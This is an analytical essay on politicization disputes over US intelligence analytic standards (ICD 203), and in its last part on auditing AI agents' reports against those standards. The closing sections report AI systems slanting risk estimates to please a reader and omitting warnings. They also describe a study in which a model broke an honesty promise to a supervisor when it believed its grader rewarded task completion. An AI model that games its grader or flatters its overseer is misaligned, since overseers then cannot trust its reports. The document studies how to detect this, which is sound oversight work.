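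On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to DNI Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment. Kent argued that sending gang members to the United States was a hostile act even if Venezuela's government "isn't specifically tasking or enabling" the gang. He wanted a new version reflecting "basic common sense" by the end of the week. On 3 April he wrote to a group of intelligence officials that they needed to do some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported in The New York Times. An ODNI spokesperson called the story "false and fabricated".

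Harding considers an innocent explanation. Policymakers may ask for a second look when new information arrives, and federal agents had been interviewing detained migrants about the gang. But the rest of the IC already knew about such interviews and had discounted them, because the migrants had reasons to offer incriminating stories. Kent also doesn't mention new evidence in his first email, as quoted. He accepts for the sake of argument that the analysts were right and asks for a different conclusion anyway. In the second email, he gives a political reason for the rewriting. If the emails are genuine, they are good evidence of attempted politicization, which nobody could have found by grading the finished memo.

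The attempt largely failed. The final version, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), appeared on 7 April with more context but the same main judgment, that the government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its movement to the United States or its operations there.

The memo does well on the tradecraft standards. It describes in half a page how analysts weighed law enforcement sources, explains why most of the IC disbelieved the contrary reports, and lists indicators such as weapons transfers. It also includes a partial dissent from the FBI, which agreed with the overall assessment but thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. A strict grader could object to "possibly assisted" and "may cooperate" because neither "possibly" nor "may" is among the directive's likelihood terms.

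The American Spectator's *US Intelligence Downplays Maduro Partnership With Tren De Aragua* gives the view of the president's supporters that the memo "downplays connections" between Maduro's government and the gang. The dispute is over how much weight the FBI's evidence deserved, and a printed dissent lets readers see it. The US government's lawyers were less open with the courts. According to the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), they relied heavily on an FBI assessment in a deportation appeal without submitting the council's memo. When the migrants' lawyers asked to add the memo, the government opposed the request.

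ODNI released the memo on 5 May in response to a freedom of information request. Later that month Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and his deputy to end what her office called the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body* (2025) reported. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, an article by a former CIA manager, says Gabbard's deputy chief of staff described the two as "Biden holdovers" whom she had removed for "politicizing intelligence".

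ODNI does not seem to have identified any politicized sentence, edit or omission. Gabbard had called the March leak a "politicization of intelligence", but she has offered no public evidence that either official was responsible. Harding finds the accusation "extremely difficult to believe" because both had served for decades. Long service is weak evidence of neutrality, but the people making the accusation should have to support it.

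The council is part of ODNI, so its staff could have taken Kent's emails directly to the analytic ombuds, who would then have had to investigate the DNI's chief of staff.

### The CIA's review of the 2016 assessment

In December 2016 President Obama ordered an assessment of Russia's role in that year's election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) concluded that Vladimir Putin had wanted to undermine public faith in US democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, who was DNI during the 2020 dispute and is now the CIA's director, had the agency's analysis directorate re-examine the assessment, especially the judgment that Putin aspired to help Trump. The result was the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025).

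The reviewers found serious problems with the process:

- Haste. The main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies.
- Uneven access. The third judgment leaned on one highly classified CIA report, which most contributors first saw at the only coordination meeting, on 19 December. More than 200 officials later received the finished assessment, so the earlier secrecy was hard to justify.
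- Agency heads. One business day before that meeting, CIA Director John Brennan told his workforce that he, the DNI and the FBI director already had a "strong consensus". The National Intelligence Council, which normally runs such assessments, saw the final draft only hours before publication. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau had no part in it.
- The Steele dossier, a set of unsubstantiated claims about Trump and Russia. The FBI's leaders insisted on including it, and Brennan agreed over the objections of his two most senior Russia managers. It went into an annex with a disclaimer, but the main text cited the annex in support of the third judgment.

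The reviewers also disagreed with the "high confidence" that the CIA and the FBI had in the third judgment. The NSA had "moderate confidence". The reviewers used the definitions in the assessment's own annex, under which high confidence generally requires good information from multiple sources. Because the assessment emphasised only one report, they concluded that the NSA's level fitted the standards better.

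Another finding closely resembles the case of the missing Karvia images. The assessment cited part of a credible report to support its first two judgments but left out a part that conflicted with the third. The omitted part and a few uncited reports suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The NSA had mentioned a possible alternative judgment, but the assessment explored none. The reviewers could discover the omission because they had the underlying intelligence.

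The reviewers accepted most of the assessment. They called it "defensible" overall and more rigorous than most IC assessments, with 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources cited. Its drafters consistently said that they had not felt pressured to reach particular conclusions. Readers had disagreed about an ambiguous clause in the crucial CIA report, but the reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the assessment's interpretation fitted it best. They also warned against treating the faults as a sign of wider problems in the IC.

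On political motive, the memo quoted ICD 203's rule on independence and argued that the rush to publish before the change of president "raised questions" about the White House's intentions. That is a much weaker claim than saying someone broke the rule. Obama's officials may have wanted to embarrass his successor, or they may have feared that the next administration would bury the work. The memo has no evidence that would show which motive they had.

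Ratcliffe described the review very differently. According to The Japan Times, he posted that Obama-era officials "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals — all to get Trump", which was more than his own reviewers had claimed. The agency's press release, CIA (2025), lists the procedural faults but leaves out the overall verdict. It quotes Ratcliffe as saying that agency heads had created "a politically charged environment". DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accuses him of encouraging "the rewriting of history".

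The review itself is harder to dismiss. The reviewers worked for a director with a strong public view of the matter, but they were examining their own directorate's work, and they called the assessment defensible, which a report written only to please him would be unlikely to do. However, they drew on CIA materials and did not coordinate their findings with the other agencies. The assessment's retired principal author denied that anyone had interfered from above and called the review "100 percent a political move" (quoted in Tompkins, *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*).

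One lesson of the review is that heavy involvement by agency heads can intimidate analysts. That applies to Brennan's involvement in 2016, but also to Ratcliffe's own insistence in 2020 on adding material about China, and to Kent's emails less than three months before the review.

Other officials went much further than the review. Gabbard accused Obama of ordering a story that he knew was untrue, and the Justice Department wanted a grand jury to investigate Brennan, former DNI James Clapper and former FBI Director James Comey. Betts thinks these charges are almost certain to fail. Curlee accepts that the review found real problems, but points out that the bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee had endorsed the original assessment. She thinks a legitimate review did not need a criminal inquiry or a press tour.

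### The 19 withdrawn or revised products

On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or "substantive revision" of 19 CIA products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders appointed by the president, had picked them out of several hundred reports from the previous decade. An internal review under the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion. According to the agency's announcement (CIA, 2026), the products fell short of tradecraft standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration".

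The announcement does not specify which standards each product failed to meet. It describes the three products that the CIA released using ICD 203's phrase "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint", but presents independence from these as one of "the President's expectations". In ICD 203, that independence is a rule that protects analysis from every policymaker, including the president.

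Neither the board's report nor Ellis's review is public. The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs ‘Compromised’ By Leftist Activism* (2026) reports that the board looked at 300 products and that the CIA withdrew 17 and revised two. The article supports the decision but notes that it is unclear how the 300 were chosen. Without that information, we can't generalize the failure rate of about 6% to CIA analysis as a whole. If the board had searched for products on gender and race, for instance, the sample would consist mostly of products on those topics.

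According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Bias*, the board's members include the former Republican congressmen Devin Nunes and Brad Wenstrup, the former Republican Party chairman Reince Priebus, and Katie Miller, a former official in the administration's cost-cutting office. Miller is married to Stephen Miller, the White House adviser who requested the Venezuela assessment. The Federalist calls the board "nonpartisan", which is hard to reconcile with its membership. Partisans can still be right about a report, but they have a greater need to show their reasoning than a neutral panel would.

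The three released products concern pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), pandemic shortages of contraceptives (2020), and women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist groups (2021). They date from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). The 2015 product came out 12 days after Clapper signed the current version of ICD 203.

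The Federalist makes the most detailed public case against the reports. It objects that the contraception report used data from groups that campaign on the issue, such as the International Planned Parenthood Federation. It also objects that the extremism report cited The Atlantic, gave no evidence of violence by the women it described, and treated enthusiasm for "traditional motherhood" as an extremist goal. It claims that the 2015 report advocated LGBT academic programmes at universities in the region.

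Some of these are fair questions under the standards. A campaign group's data may be accurate, but a source descriptor should mention the group's interest. An analyst who recommended university programmes would have crossed from analysis into policy. The Federalist also criticizes the extremism report for admitting to "minimal reporting" and reliance on open sources, but the first tradecraft standard requires that admission. The usual remedy for a missing descriptor or a stray recommendation would be to revise the report, but the CIA chose revision for only two of the 19.

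Brian O'Neill, a former senior reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, read the same three products and disagreed. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he finds clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advice, and concludes that the agency "hasn't made its case". He does not go through the standards one by one or answer the specific complaint about university programmes. He and The Federalist cannot both be right about that passage, but heavy redaction could make the disagreement hard to settle.

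### Stabile's test

*Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) examines the extremism report more closely. Stabile is a doctoral student who previously supported groups that work to prevent hate-fuelled violence. His argument mainly concerns two standards, accuracy and relevance to customers.

To assess accuracy, Stabile compares the main judgment with later events. CIA analysts wrote in 2021 that women were becoming key players in the movement, with newer roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a US court sentenced Dallas Humber to 30 years in prison for soliciting hate crimes and the murder of federal officials, and conspiring to support terrorists. She had helped run propaganda and recruitment for the Terrorgram Collective, an online extremist network, and had mentored a teenager who carried out a deadly attack in Bratislava in 2022. He also cites European Commission research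 on women's roles in such groups.

On relevance, he notes that the report dealt with supporters of two foreign groups, National Action and the Nordic Resistance Movement. The first Trump administration had named both in its 2018 counterterrorism strategy, which is good evidence that interest in the subject was not limited to the Biden administration.

Stabile's evidence on accuracy is weaker. Humber is a single case, chosen because it fits, and judging a trend requires knowing roughly how many women played such roles before and after 2021. A report can also turn out to be right despite poor tradecraft. Stabile says little about whether the authors considered alternatives or stated their uncertainty properly, so his test does not show that the report met every standard. It does make it more plausible that the withdrawal was political, because the CIA has not said what was wrong with the analysis.

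According to The Federalist, a senior CIA official called the report a prime example of how analysts should not spend their time, which is an objection to its topic. Former officials quoted by Stabile thought that the three products reflected the priorities of earlier administrations, which is what the rule on customer relevance requires. If each new administration judged old reports by its own priorities, it could find most of its predecessor's work irrelevant without discovering any bias.

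The 17 retracted reports will also disappear from CIA databases, according to a Washington Post account in IANS's *CIA retracts 19 intel reports over bias concerns*. An analyst who later wrote about women in extremist groups would then be unable to explain how the new judgment differed from the old one. ICD 203 requires such explanations in a new product, so the rule doesn't apply to a withdrawal, which doesn't produce one.

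### Who decides what is objective

The administration argues that bias was real and that earlier leaders had left it uncorrected. "There is absolutely no room for bias in our work," Ratcliffe said when he announced the 2026 withdrawals, adding that "we have a responsibility to correct the record". He has also said that the president "has trusted me with helping to end weaponization of US intelligence" (The Washington Times, 2025).

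There is some case for letting the DNI use the standards to retract reports and remove analysts. The CIA skipped its usual after-action review of the 2016 assessment because, officers told later reviewers, the subject was too politically sensitive. The ombuds's 2020 inquiry found signs of political motives among some China analysts but did not recommend disciplining anyone. The law also gives the job of upholding the standards to the DNI, who answers to an elected president. Unlike an analyst who slants reports for years, a president who abuses that authority can be voted out.

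The critics accept that someone must enforce the rules, but object to who is doing it. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that "those judgments must be made by intelligence professionals and not subject to politics" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Just Security's article warns that the standard "loses coherence" when a president or DNI takes objectivity to mean agreement with policy. The directive's meaning could change in this way while its wording stayed in force.

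Curlee writes that the firings have taught the institution to stay silent without being ordered to. O'Neill predicts that analysts will learn "what kinds of judgments bring punishment". Survey results since 2025 fit this prediction, but they are public only through second-hand accounts. Careful wording may not protect analysts. Curlee says the administration fired the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency over damage assessments that contradicted the president. Betts notes that the agency's assessment of the June 2025 strikes on Iran was explicitly preliminary and "low confidence", and that the administration repudiated it after it leaked.

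Warner's remedy is too simple, because professionals can be biased too. In 2020 career managers at the CIA tried to suppress a dissent, and ODNI's graders found nothing wrong with that year's election products. But political appointees have a more direct interest in what the analysis concludes. The rule on independence is the easiest of the standards to abuse, because it has no rubric or score. A leader can declare a breach without pointing to anything in the text.

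One check is whether leaders apply the standards to products they like. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note asserting that the Chinese Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat President Trump. According to Curlee, the note had no date, serial number, authoring office, source descriptors or likelihood terms. A CIA note on Venezuela in the same release, with more equivocal findings, had all of them. Five months earlier the CIA had withdrawn reports for breaking the same standards. Curlee is a committed critic, but anyone can check whether the two notes have a date and an authoring office.

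Tompkins, an intelligence coordinator at a federal energy regulator, takes no side on the individual disputes. He argues that ICD 203 works against unconscious bias but was never enough against deliberate political bias. He also thinks it draws too sharp a line, because the IC's annual threat assessments have always reflected which topics the sitting administration cares about. He recommends publishing the evidence for every competing hypothesis, issuing small factual judgments separately from large conclusions, and documenting what analysts left out and why. That documentation would have exposed the omission in the 2016 assessment.

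He also suggests giving readers a list of indicators instead of an unwelcome conclusion, so that the analysis is "palatable enough to survive publication". This might get a warning past a hostile director, but it comes close to the self-censorship that the critics fear. It conflicts with the directive's rule against avoiding difficult judgments.

Other proposals would keep leaders' authority intact but open its use to scrutiny. Curlee wants Congress to require a written rationale, sent to the intelligence committees, for every recall or substantive revision, and to require that any dissents be preserved. Directors could then overrule analysts "but not in the dark". She would also require written notice when a DNI removes the council's chair or a national intelligence officer, followed by an independent review by the ombuds. Just Security's article proposes recording the original wording before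 political staff edit a major assessment, and creating a review board outside ODNI. These rules would not have kept the council's leaders in their jobs, but Gabbard would have had to give a reason that someone could check.

Betts considers a future Democratic president who inherits agencies full of Trump appointees and wants to replace them. Even replacing them fairly would look like revenge. He suggests choosing top managers from the career ranks, appointing a DNI from the other party, or giving the DNI and the CIA director fixed terms. He doubts that any of these will work while American politics remains so polarized.

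### Changes at ODNI and the inquiries planned for 2027

In April 2025 Gabbard also created a Director's Initiatives Group to root out politicization and leaks. She then moved the National Intelligence Council and the staff of the President's Daily Brief from CIA headquarters to ODNI's building. Just Security's article describes a new "review group" that reportedly examines sensitive council assessments before formal coordination with other agencies. ODNI already had formal control of both offices, so the move changed little legally. The review group matters more, because it can alter a draft before analysts at other agencies can see the original and object.

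Gabbard cut ODNI's staff by about 40% in 2025, according to *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Her office also revoked security clearances that year, which disrupted intelligence sharing between agencies and with Congress. Bill Pulte became acting DNI in June 2026, after the confirmation hearing for the nominee, Jay Clayton, was canceled. Members of both parties questioned Pulte's qualifications, according to Reed's *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications* (2026). He began firing people within days, according to sources cited in ABC News' *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say* (2026). There is no public sign that Clayton, now DNI, has reversed Gabbard's changes.

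Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The House Intelligence Committee under Jim Himes plans to look into firings, self-censorship, morale, the administration's ties to intelligence contractors and its covert operations abroad. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) begins her case for such oversight with the Iran war. She argues that the White House underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned the president about it.

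Himes has promised to "tell the story of the patriots who were fired" for contradicting the president. He may well be right about why they lost their jobs, but an inquiry that assumes its conclusion will persuade few Republicans, and he accuses the administration of the same fault. The committee could do better by asking for the board's report on the 300 products, Ellis's review, the 16 products that remain secret, both versions of the Venezuela assessment, and Kent's emails.

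The committee could also test the withdrawals directly by having ODNI's graders score the 19 products mixed in with the other 281, with several graders for each product and none of them told which had been withdrawn. It would first need to establish that the CIA still has copies of the 19. If the 19 scored no worse than the rest, poor tradecraft would be an unconvincing reason for withdrawing them. The committee could also ask whether anyone had complained to an ombuds about any of the 19 before the board found them.

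## Which reporting rules could be checked in an AI system's output

Michael Ellis, the CIA deputy director whose review supported withdrawing the 19 products, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He added that in 2025 the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described that report as the work of AI alone. Neither article says whether anyone graded the report, or whether it was finished analysis or only a write-up of collected information.

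ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an IC directive in place since January 2025, requires agencies to design AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow ICD 203 and the sourcing directive. Agencies must audit their AI periodically. They must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent this. The directive does not specify how an audit should test analysis, and on analytic bias it only refers to ICD 203, which ODNI wrote for people.

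An Air Force wing's intelligence staff raised the same problem in an undated research request, Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The staff asked how anyone could verify that a language model follows the rules on objectivity, political independence and sourcing when the same input can produce different outputs and the model may invent its sources.

ODNI's main safeguard is that staff remain accountable for any analysis they base on AI, but this is weak protection if they stop checking the AI's output. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) cites studies in which many office workers replaced their own judgment with an AI tool's. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, wants ICD 203 to require analysts using generative AI to rely on their own judgment and be able to explain it. Auditors would still need a way to test the tool's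 output.

### The standards as tests

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to move patient records to new software. Before the move, the agent reports to a manager who can stop it. Like the cabinet secretary reading about Karvia, she cannot read the evidence behind the report, which in her case is thousands of log entries. But her auditors can test an AI system in ways that no agency could test an analyst, such as changing one fact in the evidence and asking again.

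The table gives a requirement and a test for each tradecraft standard and for the separate rule on independence. The requirements on citations, assumptions and alternatives are adapted from McMahon's. The other requirements and all the tests are inferences from the wording of ICD 203, not published proposals.

| Standard | Requirement on the AI's report | Test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
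| Sources | Every factual claim cites a passage that supports it | Show a checker only the claim and the passage, and count failures | Relevant passages the system did not cite |
| Uncertainty | Every forecast has a listed term and a number, with confidence in a separate sentence | Record outcomes and compare them with the stated chances | Forecasts the system avoided making |
| Evidence and assumptions | The report names the assumptions its judgment depends on | Reverse an assumption in the evidence and see whether the judgment moves | Assumptions the testers share |
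| Alternatives | The report gives the strongest rival explanation and its weaknesses | Have experts list serious rivals beforehand, then look for them | Rivals the experts overlooked |
| Relevance | The report covers the consequences for the overseer's decision | Ask overseers what they would still need to know before deciding | Slant in a useful report |
| Argument | The main message comes first, and significant contrary evidence appears | Plant contrary evidence and count how often the report mentions it | Contrary evidence the system never received |
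| Change | A changed judgment comes with its reason | Compare with the last report, and run the old evidence again | Errors that both reports share |
| Accuracy | The report answers hard questions clearly enough to score | Ask questions with known answers, and count errors and evasions | Questions nobody can yet answer |
| Visuals | Each chart matches its data | Redraw the chart from the data | A misleading choice of data |
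| Independence | The reader's preference does not move the judgment | Vary only that preference | Slant that disappears when the system recognises a test |

An earlier attempt to apply ICD 203 to AI stayed closer to how ODNI grades people. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) rates a system from 0 to 3 on each of the nine standards. A system that summarises reports might score "good" for separating evidence from judgment if it links each summary to the underlying reports and its documentation explains the assumptions behind its data and model. It would score poorly on analysis of alternatives if it offered only one summary when noisy or scarce data warranted several. The paper's three worked cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate the scorecard but don't show that it works.

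*PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a paper on designing trustworthy AI, reports that researchers have since compared the scorecard with established trust questionnaires. The comparison is a poor check for oversight because users may well trust a system that tells them what they want to hear. An auditor needs to know whether the trust is deserved.

### Whether the citation supports the claim

The simplest failure is a citation to something that does not exist, which software can catch by trying to open it. A citation to a real source that supports only a weaker claim than the one made is harder to catch. If the agent writes "the March rehearsal succeeded" and cites a log entry reading "completed with 212 warnings", the link works but the manager is still misled. The checker should therefore see only the claim and the cited passage, because the rest of the report might make the claim sound reasonable.

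McMahon would require an AI tool to mark which words come directly from a source and to describe what was observed before labeling it. In his example, a surveillance report on an espionage suspect, the tool should state that the suspect ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. If it then calls the driving evasive, it should cite a source that describes what evasive driving looks like. Under the same rule, the hospital report would include "212 warnings", but "succeeded" would need a supporting argument.

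AI systems can also use each other's reports as sources. According to MeriTalk, ODNI's standard for open-source material covers how officers should cite AI-generated reports and services. An auditor could add a requirement that each citation trace back to a source other than an AI summary. Otherwise, five systems could repeat one system's mistake and appear to corroborate it.

A report can follow the format of ICD 203 and still contain errors of fact. Outside government, Joohn Choe published standing instructions in March 2026 for making an AI model follow the nine standards, according to *R0054/2026-03-31/C001* (2026), one of a series of fact-checks on a personal website. The series also follows ICD 203's format and appears to be partly AI-written. Another entry, *R0002/2026-03-13/C001* (2026), gives a likelihood term with its range, states its confidence on a separate line, and justifies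 that confidence by citing an ODNI web page. It then states with high confidence that "remote" is not an ICD 203 term, but the directive's table lists "remote" directly below "almost no chance". Checking the claim against the directive would have exposed the mistake, but a grader looking only for the right headings would have given the entry good marks.

In an older experiment with AI drafting, missing support was a bigger problem than false statements. *SMARTBOOK* (Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that writes situation reports from news articles and links to its sources. An expert analyst who edited its summaries removed less than 2.5% of the text and spent most of the effort adding evidence. That is encouraging for a first draft, but the analyst may not have noticed everything the system left out. The study did not apply ICD 203's grading scale, and today's models are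 far stronger.

### Scoring the likelihood terms

An auditor can score an AI system's likelihood terms as Mandel and Barnes scored Canadian analysts' forecasts, and can collect the data much faster. If the hospital's agent called 200 events "likely" and 124 of them happened, the rate would be 62%, inside the 55–80% band, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If it had used the term only 20 times, the margin would be about 21 points, too wide to tell good calibration from bad. Questions about past events would supply more data, but the system may have seen the answers in training, so the auditor should use events that happened after training.

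Calibration alone is easy to fake. Suppose 60% of the events in a test happen. A system that says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and of no help to anyone. Another system says 90% for half of the events and 30% for the other half, and is right about both rates. It is equally well calibrated but far more useful, and the squared-error score separates the two:

- always 60%: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- 90% and 30%: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.15

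So the auditor needs both measures and should also choose the questions. An agent that chose its own questions could fill the record with safe forecasts, such as whether the server will still be running tomorrow.

Auditors also need to check separately whether the system's probability terms match its numerical estimates. They can give it the same evidence in repeated runs, asking for a word in some and a number in others. If the system answers "unlikely" when asked for a word but its numbers average 12%, a manager who looks up the ICD 203 range for "unlikely", 20–45%, will overestimate the risk. ICD 203 has no such check because it does not require analysts to record a number behind the word.

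### Testing stated assumptions and alternatives

When a human analyst writes "we assume the backup works", it is hard to check whether the judgment relied on that assumption, because the analyst can't forget the case and start again with different facts. With an AI system, an auditor can edit the file to say that the backup has failed and give it to a fresh copy of the system. If the estimated risk of losing records stays at 40% over 100 runs, the stated assumption had no effect on the judgment. The auditor can also change facts the report never mentioned. If moving the switch from Saturday to Monday doubles the estimate, the estimate depended on the day of the switch, which the agent's report to the manager left out.

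McMahon asks for part of this when he requires a tool's assumptions to stay consistent and to change when new information contradicts them. In his surveillance example, a later report shows that someone other than the suspect was driving, and the tool should revise its findings. An auditor could extend the example by running the case with and without the later report.

Alternative explanations need a stricter test when an AI writes the report. An analyst takes time to write each one, so a paper with three serious alternatives is some evidence of effort. A language model can list twenty in seconds, so the number means little. The auditor should have experts write down the serious rival explanations before seeing the report, then check whether the report includes them. For the hospital, the experts might suspect that faulty monitoring software, rather than damaged records, caused the rehearsal's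 warnings. A report that mentions only "unforeseen technical issues" would fail.

McMahon adds that the tool must explain why the alternative was less persuasive than the main judgment, and whether the weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the reasoning. The auditor can also test this explanation by changing the file. If the agent rejects the monitoring theory because no other hospital has reported the fault, it should rate the theory as more likely when the auditor adds such a report.

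The Cipher Brief's opinion article argues that AI can now test competing hypotheses at a scale that was too slow and laborious for analysts. It probably can, but testing many hypotheses against the evidence does not help if someone chose that evidence to suit one of them.

### Changes of judgment and changes of model

ICD 203 recognises two reasons for a change in an analyst's judgment: new information and different reasoning. An AI system's judgment can also change because its developer replaced the model. Suppose the agent put the risk of losing records at 35% in March and 60% in April. An auditor then runs April's model on March's evidence and gets 55%. By this reckoning, the change of model accounts for 20 of the 25 points and the new evidence for only five. A report that attributed the rise to April's evidence would look fine to a grader, even though that explanation would be mostly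 wrong.

This test requires the overseer to keep the old evidence, the exact instructions and, ideally, the old model. ODNI's AI directive requires agencies to keep track of a model's origins throughout its life and to keep testing for unexpected shifts in performance. The Cipher Brief's article goes further and calls for the standards themselves to cover data inputs, prompt tracing, and the reasons for choosing a model. All of these would help an auditor explain why a judgment changed, but none is in ICD 203.

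### When AI does the grading

Checking every citation in every report would take more people than most overseers have, so another AI system will probably do much of the checking, as in Ellis's plan to compare drafts against the standards. Averaging several human graders' scores cancels some of their errors, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors, which averaging cannot remove.

The formula for averaging graders can be adapted to show the effect. As before, *V* is the variation that comes from the reports, *E* is the variation from grading errors and *k* is the number of graders. Let *s* be the share of the errors that all copies have in common. Then

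reliability of *k* copies = *V* ÷ (*V* + *E* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*))

With the human figures of 0.366 for *V* and 0.634 for *E*, 15 independent graders reach a reliability of 0.90. Suppose, for illustration, that copies of a model were individually no better than those people and shared half of their errors. Fifteen copies would then reach only 0.52, and no number of copies would get past 0.54. An auditor who measured the copies' agreement would also mistake their shared errors for real differences between reports, and would estimate a single copy's reliability at about 0.68 when it was actually 0.37.

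An AI grader should therefore be tested by inserting faults into sound reports, not by measuring agreement. The test would count how many of the faults the grader finds and how many it reports where none exist. Some faults should leave the text looking perfect, such as the deletion of a paragraph of contrary evidence, and the grader should have access to the full file.

The grader should also be a different model from the writer. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, tested five models on intelligence training exercises and used GPT-4, one of the five, to rate the resulting narratives for relevance, coverage and thoughtfulness. They also compared the narratives with the exercises' official solutions, which is a sounder check. They concluded that the models could not get beyond superficial reasoning, but those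 models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are much weaker than today's.

### Varying only what the reader wants

The rule on independence, which has no grading scale for human analysts, may be the easiest to test experimentally in an AI system. An auditor can give the system the same evidence many times, vary only the preference the reader reveals, and measure how much the system's judgment changes. This measures one form of sycophancy, the tendency to fit an answer to what the reader seems to want.

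Such a test is rarely possible with human analysts, because an analyst who has judged a case will remember the first answer. Researchers therefore have to give different versions of the case to different people, as Otzipka and Volbert did in their study of expert witnesses. With an AI system, an auditor can start hundreds of fresh copies, none of which has access to the others' answers.

Suppose the auditor runs the hospital case 600 times, in random order. In 200 runs the request is neutral. In another 200 the manager mentions that she hopes to switch on Saturday because the old software's licence is about to expire. In the remaining 200 she would welcome a delay because her staff are tired. The agent must estimate the chance of losing records. (These results are invented.)

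| What the manager wants | Average estimate | Official term | Reports that mention the 212 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference given | 40% | unlikely | 190 of 200 |
| To switch on Saturday | 31% | unlikely | 120 of 200 |
| To delay | 46% | roughly even chance | 196 of 200 |

The gap between the two preferences is 15 percentage points. If individual answers typically vary by about 12 points around their average, the margin of error on the gap is

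1.96 × 12 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 2.4 points

so chance is not a plausible explanation. With one run for each preference, the margin would be about 33 points and the gap would be lost in the noise. That is why the auditor has to repeat the test, and why a single embarrassing example of a flattering answer proves little.

If the hospital postpones whenever the risk exceeds 35%, the manager who wants to switch gets an estimate low enough to go ahead, while a manager who expressed no preference gets one that requires her to postpone. Both estimates would be described as "unlikely", so an auditor who recorded only the official terms would miss the most dangerous part of the slant.

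The last column may be more valuable than the estimates because it shows what the reports left out. Graders of human reports cannot see what an analyst omitted, but the auditor assembled this file and knows that it contained the 212 warnings. The warnings appear in 95% of the neutral reports and 60% of the reports for the manager who wants to switch.

Some differences between the reports are legitimate. A manager with an expiring licence needs to know what an extension would cost, and under the relevance standard the report should tell her. But the estimate should stay the same, because the licence date has no bearing on whether records will survive. The auditor must also keep evidence out of the stated preference. If the manager writes that she is sure the backup works, the agent has some reason to lower its estimate.

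A system can pass the test and still write bad reports. It would show no gap if it always answered 50%, or if it favoured its developer whoever was reading. The auditor would therefore need to vary the developer's interest separately and combine the test with the accuracy scores.

A gap in percentage points also understates slant at the extremes, so the auditor should compare odds for rare disasters. A fall from 4% to 1% is only three points, but it cuts the odds to about a quarter, from 1:24 to 1:99. The 15-point fall from 46% to 31% cuts them roughly in half.

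### Models that side with their grader

An AI system might tailor its output to the automated grader used in its training, as well as to the manager. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the grader scores outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A model could learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by changing what models believe about their grader.

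Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leaders who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then did the same tasks. If each copy did what its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders.

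The researchers needed two opposed preferences because an earlier design with only one had failed. Models told what one authority wanted tended to infer that other authorities wanted the same. The hospital auditor has the same problem with the manager's confidence in the backup, and reversing the preferences helps in both cases. The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. In short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

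The main results concern saved copies from different stages of training OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking the promise:

| How often the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents said the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
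| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. Belief about the grader raised the odds that the model would break its promise by a factor of about 2 for the early model and nearly 70 for the late model. The late model already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the large change came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, which led it to become honest.

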